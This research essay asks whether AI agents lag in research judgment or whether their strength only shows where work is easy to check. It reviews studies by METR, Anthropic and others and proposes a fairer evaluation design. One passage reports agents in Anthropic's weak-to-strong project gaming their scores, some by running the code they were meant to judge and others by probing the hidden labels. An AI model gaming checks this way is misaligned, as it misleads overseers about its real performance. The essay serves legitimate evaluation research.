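| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

On two conversation benchmarks, training with automatic checks produced 45% and 71% of the improvement that training with a reward model did. The shortfall is consistent with a training effect, but the gains show that a skill can improve a good deal without an automatic check for it.

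Another language model graded the conversations, and its grades may favor the same qualities as the reward model's scores. Part of the reward model's lead could therefore be a scoring effect, though the lead persisted on the second benchmark after a correction for length and formatting. Conversation is also very different from research judgment. Fine-tuning has made small models much better at two tasks closer to research, predicting journal tiers and predicting the winners of published comparisons, which suggests that a lack of labels had limited their performance.

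The timing of AI progress fits a training effect too. Epoch AI finds that progress sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, and warns that it may have sped up less on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. Developers also have a reason to train on whatever evaluators measure. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's time horizon covers exactly the skills that AI companies are concentrating on.

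### Where agents do weeks of work

METR found the same divide in its study of agents inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program, finding security flaws or making code faster, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. In MirrorCode, one of the checkable benchmarks, agents recreate a program without seeing its source code. METR reports that they did this with a 16,000-line program.

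METR based its overall picture on six benchmarks, information from the companies, public reports and eight open-ended challenge tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The *Progress Report* gives no score for the weaker skills. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* explains that evaluators usually run open-ended tasks only a few times, often with some human intervention, and assess them by reading the agents' logs. METR's finding therefore probably compares skills scored in different ways. It is good evidence that agents are strong where work is easy to check. It can't show why they are weaker elsewhere, because those tasks were harder to score, probably harder to train on, and different in other respects. Outwitting an adversary is also a different skill from choosing an experiment.

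METR's earlier paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rated tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or limited resources, and found that models did much worse on the messier ones.

A 2026 analysis of METR's transcripts tried to identify the cause and mostly failed. Its author had GPT-5.4 rate METR's time-horizon tasks on about 25 properties, including whether an agent could easily check its own score and whether the task resembled common training data. He or she then compared these ratings with how easy each task was for its length, using results averaged across four recent models. If METR's curve predicts a 50% success rate and agents succeed 70% of the time, the task is 20 points easier than expected.

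The three properties the author named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Of the other properties, only whether known approaches were enough to solve the task had a significant effect, and it was barely significant, on only one of three measures. The author concluded that the agents' uneven abilities are hard to explain with simple properties of tasks.

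But the author blames the null result mainly on the data and the method, and still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others. The confidence intervals were wide, and the author spot-checked only some of GPT-5.4's ratings. More importantly, a program can grade every task in the set, so the tasks may differ too little in ease of checking to reveal its effect. A study of whether height helps in basketball would have a similar problem if it looked only at professionals. The result casts doubt on whether ease of checking explains differences among software tasks, but it is little evidence about the difference between software and research judgment.

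### Checks that help while the agent works

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that an easy check helps in two ways. Developers can use it in training, and the agent can use it while working, by writing tests and fixing whatever fails. A bad decision does little harm if the next test run reveals it.

Some tasks are easy for a developer to score but hard for the agent to check, for example because the developer keeps the answer hidden. If training alone explained why agents do better on checkable tasks, they should do about as well on these as on tasks they can check themselves. Greenblatt thinks they do much worse, and that performance drops less between these tasks and ones nobody can check easily. That is an impression rather than a measurement, but if it is right, much of the agents' advantage on checkable tasks comes from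 feedback during the work.

Feedback also makes long projects easier to split up. A commenter on the post argues that a huge team whose members each knew little about a project could finish many of these tasks through small fixes. If so, an agent that completes months of work may be able to manage only a few days of it at a time.

Greenblatt also tried agents on both kinds of work, giving them a quick way to check their results. He estimates that they did three to twelve months of useful work on two large software projects. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They struggled mainly with finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how much time to give each. Since the agents had a quick check in both cases, this is some evidence for a real gap in ability. However, people had already optimised the research target heavily,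 so the easy gains were gone, and he hasn't disclosed the tasks.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong project

A larger test of judgment with a quick check comes from Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents study how a weak model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

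PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 70% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, tested them with cheap experiments and decided what to try next. These are research choices, so the result is evidence against the view that models are weak at every kind of judgment.

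The two numbers alone make the comparison with people look more impressive than it is. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while the researchers worked for 112 hours between them, assuming eight-hour days. The researchers were also adjusting existing methods rather than looking for new ones.

People also made the largest choices by picking the problem, the metric, the models and the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still nearly tripled the human score.

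The agents' methods transferred only partly to other settings. The best one, developed on chat data, reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. A high score on the chosen metric was therefore not enough to make a method useful in production. The discoveries may still have value, because the team suspects that its own set-up was partly to blame for the failed transfer.

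The agents also cheated. On the coding data, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which gave them the answers without the teacher. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the hidden labels. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but the agents could still submit as many honest attempts as they liked, so they used the test data as a guide for improving their scores.

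### Many attempts in place of good choices

Anthropic suggests that testing many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Suppose a researcher's ideas work 20% of the time and she has time to test four. Her chance of at least one success is 59%. An agent whose ideas work only 2% of the time, a tenth as often, has a 95% chance if it can test 150. By allowing many attempts, a quick check can therefore make judgment look better than it is, much as repeated submissions do with conference acceptances.

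An early experiment in the weak-to-strong project supports this. When Claude had to produce a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much slower progress than when they developed ideas as they worked. Many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work. The researchers never tested this at full scale, and people who had to commit to their ideas in advance might do badly too.

Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026 has a similar imbalance. Claude looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. On deception, its methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. But Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, and the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. Anthropic doesn't treat this as much of a direct comparison.

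The follow-up partly addresses the worry about transfer. Claude's methods kept working on benchmarks it hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same known technique.

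People still seem to have an advantage in the NanoGPT speedrun, a well-known contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, where results are quick to check. According to The Decoder, two of the contest's most active contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs on a version that counts training steps. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, but the human record was 2,600. METR (2026) warns that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that successes are more likely to be reported.

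### The four kinds of task

The table gives one result for each combination of skill and ease of checking.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | METR: agents rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a task that would take people weeks | METR: none of 15 patches was ready for a project to accept |
| Judgment | Wen, Qiu and colleagues: agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, against 23% for two researchers | Baig and colleagues: the best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, against 77% for researchers |

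Models do well in the left column and poorly in the right, whichever skill is involved. A training effect would produce this pattern, but so would feedback during the work, because an agent can usually run the same checks as its developer.

The results also come from different dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote the 15 patches, while the best model in Baig and colleagues' test was Claude Fable 5. Many of Anthropic's staff now consider Claude's code about as good as human code. If independent reviewers agreed, execution would be strong even where it is hard to check, and the remaining weakness, in judgment, would look much more like a real gap. A review of current models' code by project maintainers would therefore help settle whether the gap in judgment is real.

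### Progress that a pass mark hides

Even if judgment is weaker today, it may be improving steadily without anyone noticing. Suppose a research project succeeds only if an agent gets ten independent decisions right.

| Chance of getting each decision right | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Someone who sees only whether the project is usable would notice little change between the first two rows, then a fairly sudden jump in success.

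One researcher showed something similar with real models. Twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to reproduce an experiment in which two players debate what digit an image shows. The players take turns revealing pixels to a judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. One otherwise good attempt lacked a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two opponents cooperate.

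The researcher adds that in 2023 this task would have looked impossible to train with automatic rewards, because the attempts were too poor for a check to separate better from worse. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could separate them. The same task can therefore go from hard to easy to check as models improve.

This is a good argument against inferring "no progress" from "not yet useful", but it is weaker as a forecast about judgment. The 14 requirements exist because someone had already designed the experiment, so the task mostly tests execution. Nobody has a comparable list for choosing a research problem. Progress on parts of a task can also stall before an AI can do the whole task.

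Pass marks probably distort the usual picture of which research skills AI acquires last. Execution benchmarks include tasks of many lengths, so even a weak model passes some and later models visibly pass more. Conference acceptance sets a single high bar, so improvement below it doesn't show. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which uses a graded scale, have risen since late 2024.

### How far each explanation survives

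The simplest form of the scoring-artifact explanation looks wrong. If it were right, careful scoring would show that models are strong at all four kinds of task, but maintainers lowered the execution scores, and expert reviewers found specific faults in the agents' research decisions. A scoring artifact could still explain much of the measured gap in hard-to-check judgment, because nobody has carried out the proposals that TASTE's experts and models disagreed about.

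A real gap that affects all judgment equally is also hard to reconcile with the weak-to-strong project, unless the project's results came almost entirely from making many attempts. A narrower gap remains plausible. Greenblatt's trials and the speedrun suggest that agents struggle more to find and choose new ideas than to improve a program step by step, even when a check is available.

The training effect fits the overall pattern best, but the direct evidence for it comes from small models, and reliance on feedback during the work would produce much the same pattern. The two explanations would call for different remedies. If training is the cause, better labels should improve a model's choices even when it gets no feedback. If agents mainly depend on feedback, they will keep needing many attempts and will remain weak on questions where each attempt takes a researcher months.

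## Design a fairer comparison

A fair test of whether judgment lags behind execution would give the same models judgment and execution tasks in the same month, and score both in the same ways. The evidence so far, including the four results in the two-by-two table, falls well short of that. An evaluator can run a fairer test, and nearly all of the extra cost comes from carrying out research ideas.

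### Score both skills by the same methods

Psychologists have also faced this problem. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire about honesty partly measures honesty and partly how people fill in questionnaires. To separate the two, they recommend measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting the correlations between all the scores in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

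An evaluator could build four kinds of research-skill task from one project, such as the one about the small language model that got worse at arithmetic.

| | Automatic check | Blind expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Write the script that mixes arithmetic problems into the training data, and pass tests | Write a similar script, which engineers accept or reject |
| Judgment | Pick the best of five mixtures, all of which the evaluator then trains | Propose the next experiment, which researchers compare with other proposals |

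All four tasks should take a skilled person about the same amount of time, say two hours. The evaluator should also measure how easy each one is to check by having two scorers mark a sample independently and recording their time and agreement. Otherwise the "hard to check" judgment tasks may be much harder to check than the "hard to check" execution tasks.

She then runs many models on all four and correlates their scores. The numbers below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities.

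| | Execution, automatic | Judgment, automatic | Execution, experts | Judgment, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, automatic | (0.90) | | | |
| Judgment, automatic | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Execution, experts | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Judgment, experts | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 | (0.75) |

Campbell and Fiske would compare these correlations as follows.

1. Two measures of the same skill should agree. Here they do so weakly (0.35 for execution, 0.30 for judgment).
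2. They should agree more than measures that share neither skill nor method (0.25 and 0.20). They do, but only just.
3. They should also agree more than measures of different skills that share a method (0.70 and 0.65). They fall far short.

In this example, the measurement method affects the correlations more than the skill does. The usual comparison would measure execution with the automatic check and judgment with expert ratings, and that pair has the lowest correlation in the table, 0.20. A reader who saw only that number might conclude that the two skills are barely related.

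Real tables often look like this. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. A shared score format had about twice the effect of a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a language model did the grading, the effect of a shared concept vanished. None of these benchmarks measures research judgment, but many tests of judgment also use a language model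 to grade answers.

The table needs many models. With 30, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.63, and one of 0.70 has an interval from 0.45 to 0.85, so even the large difference in the example would be uncertain. Models from one developer also resemble each other, so 30 models provide less information than 30 independent ones would. If the evaluator tests only the leading models, their similar abilities will lower every correlation.

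If the two measures of judgment don't agree at all, either may be a bad measure, or judgment may not be a single skill. Picking the best of five mixtures and thinking of a new experiment could easily be different abilities. High correlations are ambiguous too, because a general ability that helps with everything would also produce them. Stanford AIMS Lab defines a valid test as one whose scores vary because the quality itself varies, so an evaluator could learn more by changing the skill on purpose, for example by training a model on judgment tasks with automatic checks. If experts then also preferred the model's proposals, the training probably improved its judgment and not only its test-taking.

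However, correlations can't show which skill is behind. If every model scored 20 points lower on judgment, the correlations in the table would stay the same. Finding out which skill is behind requires measuring both on the same scale.

### Choose a common scale

One possible measure is the human percentile, the share of researchers a model beats. The same researchers should take both tests, because otherwise a difference between the two groups could look like a difference between skills. With forty researchers, the estimated percentile for a model near the middle would be accurate to within about 15 percentage points.

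Percentiles still favour whichever skill is easier to score. Suppose a model is truly one standard deviation above the average researcher in both skills, which puts it at the 84th percentile. On a noisy test, luck spreads people's scores out, so the model stands out less. Its apparent distance from the average is

apparent distance = true distance × √reliability

If the execution test has a reliability of 0.9 and the judgment test 0.25, the model appears at the 83rd percentile in execution and the 69th in judgment. The 14-point gap comes entirely from noise. For a model below the average researcher, the same noise would make its judgment look better than it is. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the model's standardized score on each test by √reliability. Lengthening the judgment test would also help, but reaching 0.9 by length alone would take 27 times as many questions.

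Percentiles also stop being useful once a model beats everyone. An evaluator can instead measure progress per unit of compute, or how long a project takes to reach a fixed target with a given amount of compute. The evaluator varies whether people or the model choose the experiments, and whether people or the model carry them out. The table gives invented results, in days.

| | People carry out | Model carries out |
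|---|---|---|
| People choose | 40 | 20 |
| Model chooses | 50 | 25 |

Replacing people with the model as executor halves the time, while replacing them as chooser increases it by a quarter. Because both effects are in the same unit, the evaluator can say that this model is better than people at execution and worse at judgment. This is probably the better scale when a project has a measurable target. It doesn't help with deciding which target to pursue, where percentiles based on expert review may be the only option.

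### Choosing what to run under a fixed budget

Part of this design already exists. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) kept the executor fixed and changed only how an agent chose its experiments. The agent writes machine-learning code for a set task and keeps a tree of the solutions it has tried.

1. It takes the solution with the best score so far.
2. It writes 15 possible modifications.
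3. A preference model, which is a language model with no extra training, compares the modifications two at a time in a knockout tournament. It sees their code and the scores of earlier solutions.
4. The agent runs only the winner and adds the result to the tree.

In the comparison condition, the agent picked one of the modifications at random. Foster and colleagues ran each version ten times on each of 20 tasks, with 24 hours on one chip per run. A score of 0 matches the worst agent on record, and 1 matches the best published result.

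| How the agent chose | Score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Preference model, reading only | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Preference model, with five-minute pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best, with the extra time not counted | 0.748 | not given |

The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the modifications and chose between them, so a stronger model can't explain the gain. Reading closed 42% of the gap between random choice and the ceiling in the last row, and pilot experiments closed 70%. The evidence is not overwhelming, though, because a run with either preference model had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and the 95% intervals begin just above 50%.

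This captures one part of research judgment, choosing which experiment to run next. The task, the measure of success and the budget were given. The agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so the preference model never had to decide whether a disappointing line of work deserved another try, a choice Foster and colleagues leave to future work. The preference model also did not choose which problem to take up or when to stop. The ceiling is also limited, because the option with the best immediate score is not always the best to build on.

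No person took part, so the result doesn't show how the preference model compares with a researcher. To test that, a researcher could choose from the same 15 modifications, given the same history. This would measure her judgment and the model's on the same scale, since their choices would be carried out the same way.

### Give people and models the same information and enough time

In one of the research environments in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, records of earlier experiments improved predictions more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning did. The worst of 13 models with records had a rank correlation of 0.64 between its predictions and the results, compared with 0.62 for the best model without them. Without records, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

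The evaluator therefore has to choose between a thin comparison, where both sides see only the proposal, and a rich one, where both get the project's full records, a literature search and a chance to run pilots. The rich version takes more resources but is closer to how researchers decide. It may also change the answer. When Foster and colleagues tested preference models on 1,000 pairs of past solutions, three leading models that only read the code picked the more promising solution in each pair 65% to 67% of the time. A GPT-5 agent that could run pilots for five minutes was right 79% of the time. Thirty minutes raised that to 83%, and four hours to 84%.

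Those last two figures suggest a way to decide how much time is enough. The evaluator can score both sides after ten minutes, an hour and a day, and stop when extra time no longer helps. Giving both sides equal time may not be fair, since a model reads a long log in seconds. If the model trained on questions with answers, people should also get some for practice. Gong and colleagues' models trained on such questions, but their experts did not.

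### Ask in several wordings

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much a verdict can depend on the wording of the question. They extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and removed the results. They classed each proposal as sound or flawed using the reviewers' scores for the paper's soundness, leaving out middling scores. Twelve models judged whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. Under the standard wording, the models had to give a structured assessment. Under a stricter wording, they had to assume a proposal was weak unless it was clearly strong.

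| | Flawed proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models, standard | 26.0% | 91.8% | 59% |
| 12 models, strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 74.6% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2% | 97.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 66.4% | 69% |

With the standard wording, the models approved 74% of the flawed proposals, which Ho and colleagues call an optimism bias. With the strict wording, they approved about 20%. But the average in the last column barely changed, so the strict wording mostly made the models less likely to approve any proposal, without making them much better at distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

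The wording also determines which model scores higher. GPT-5.4 leads by seven points with the standard wording and trails by 19 with the strict one, but the two models score about the same when each is tested with the wording that suits it better.

The reviewers had seen the full papers, which might explain some of the models' apparent leniency. To check, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard wording, the models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged flawed. But the models could detect flaws. When the team planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

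An evaluator building a skill profile is safer asking which of two proposals is better, because a general tendency to say yes can't affect the answer. If she needs yes-or-no verdicts, she can ask for a probability and report how well it separates good proposals from bad at every cut-off. Either way, she should write perhaps five wordings of the question in advance, use them all for people as well as models, and report the spread of results. If she wants to give each model its best wording, she should choose it using a separate set of questions, or luck will inflate the score.

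### Carry out preferred and rejected ideas

If an evaluator carries out only the ideas a judge prefers, she learns whether those work but not whether the rejected ones would have worked better. She should therefore carry out both ideas in a randomly chosen set of pairs.

Both ideas should also receive the same effort. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that effort was unequal in their test on past solutions. They labelled each solution with the best score that any later version of it reached, but the original agent had spent more time developing solutions that started well, so slow starters had less chance to improve. Giving each idea the same number of hours avoids this, although a limit of 20 hours will favour ideas that produce results quickly.

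The people who carry out the ideas should not know where each idea came from or who preferred it. Rewriting every idea in one style may not hide this, so the evaluator should ask them at the end to guess each idea's source. If they do much better than chance, the evaluator should report that the blinding failed.

### How many pairs, and at what cost

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model that picks the better idea 60% of the time is really better than a coin toss. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent pairs she needs is

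n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)²

which comes to about 195. With TASTE's 92 pairs, she would detect the difference slightly less than half the time, even if no two pairs shared a proposal.

Comparing a model that is right 60% of the time with researchers who are right 70% of the time takes about 350 pairs per group if the two groups judge different pairs. If both judge the same pairs, the evaluator can carry out far fewer of them. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect who scores higher. If they disagree on 40% of pairs, a 10-point lead means the researchers are right in 62.5% of the disagreements. Detecting that takes about 125 disagreements, so the evaluator would collect opinions on about 310 pairs but carry out only those 125.

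The table assumes about 100 hours per idea, as in Si and colleagues' second study, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Comparison | Pairs to carry out | Projects | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% against chance | 195 | 390 | 39,000 | 20 |
| 60% against 70%, different pairs | 700 | 1,400 | 140,000 | 70 |
| 60% against 70%, disagreements only | 125 | 250 | 25,000 | 12.5 |

At an assumed $50 an hour, the labour costs about $2 million, $7 million and $1.25 million. Computing may add little. The 2,653 experiments in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* averaged 65 chip-hours each, ranging from an average of 16 for tuning how a finished model runs to about 400 for reinforcement learning on code. But a project that needs dozens of the larger runs would spend more on chips than on labour.

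These are minimum numbers. If the better idea loses 15% of the time because of a bug or an unlucky run, the evaluator needs about twice as many pairs. Using each idea in several pairs saves work, but the pairs are then no longer independent. An evaluator who carries out only the pairs on which the two sides disagree can't estimate how often either side is right overall. That also requires carrying out a random sample of the pairs on which they agree.

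Testing smaller decisions would save the most time. Replacing the 250 projects with experiments that take two working days each would reduce the total to 4,000 hours, or two working years, which an AI company or a government institute could fund. The evaluator should label the result as a test of choosing the next experiment, not of choosing a project.

### Agents as executors

Agents could do the work instead. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of agent work, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, 25,000 hours would cost about $560,000, a little under half the cost of hiring people. Agents also work around the clock, so the main gain may be the time saved. Kanke's agents attempted 415 small experiments, which shows that the scale is realistic.

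But using agents mixes the two skills again. Suppose every idea in the sample would work 60% of the time if carried out properly, and agents properly carry out 90% of simple ideas and 60% of complicated ones. The simple ideas will appear to succeed 54% of the time and the complicated ones 36%. If the model picks simple ideas and the researchers pick complicated ones, the model will look 18 percentage points better at choosing, but the whole difference will come from the agents' weaker execution of complicated ideas.

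To limit this, the evaluator can record "the agent didn't finish" separately from "the idea didn't work". She can also use an executor from a different developer than the model whose judgment she is testing. Most usefully, she can have people repeat a random fifth of the projects. If the winners are mostly the same, she can trust the agents' results on the rest, and if not, she knows roughly how large the error is. Repeating those projects adds 5,000 hours of human work to the 250-project design.

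Bansal and colleagues' comparison of two executors suggests that precise instructions also help. But ideas precise enough for any agent to follow are a narrow sample of research. Agents are a reasonable choice for testing which experiment to run next, but they aren't yet a substitute for people when the choice is between projects that take months.

### Fix the analysis before the results exist

An evaluator who tries five independent analyses of pure noise has a 23% chance that at least one will look significant. Judgment tests involve many choices, including which wording to use, how to count ties, which pairs to drop and which of 20 models to feature. She should publish her choices before collecting any data, along with the one comparison that will decide the question. She can still explore the data afterwards if she labels the findings as exploratory.

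The researcher should also state in advance what result would count against her view. Someone who attributes the gap between the two skills to scoring could predict that it will shrink by at least half once both are scored the same way. Without a number, almost any shrinkage would seem to confirm the idea.

The questions should be newer than the models' training data, so that the models can't answer from memory. Ho and colleagues tested for this by using only proposals from ICLR 2026 and models whose training data ended earlier. The models approved 77% of the flawed proposals, compared with 74% on the full set, so memory doesn't explain their leniency. An evaluator can also guard against memory by carrying out new ideas and collecting every verdict before the results exist, but she still needs to search for earlier papers that tried the same ideas.

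### A checklist for a published skill profile

Few published profiles will meet all of these standards. A reader can still learn a good deal by asking the following.

1. Did the same models do both kinds of task at about the same time?
2. Did the evaluator score execution with tests and judgment with opinions?
3. What would guessing score, and what did people score with the same information, time and rules?
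4. How often do the experts agree with one another, and could they share a preference that has nothing to do with quality?
5. How many independent items are there? Fewer than about 200 pairs can easily miss a 10-point difference.
6. Does the ranking survive a change of wording?
7. Did anyone carry out the ideas, including the rejected ones, and was the executor good enough to give them a fair trial?
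8. Could the model have seen the answers or exploited the automatic check?
9. Which choices, such as the problem, the measure of success or the shortlist, did people make before the test began?
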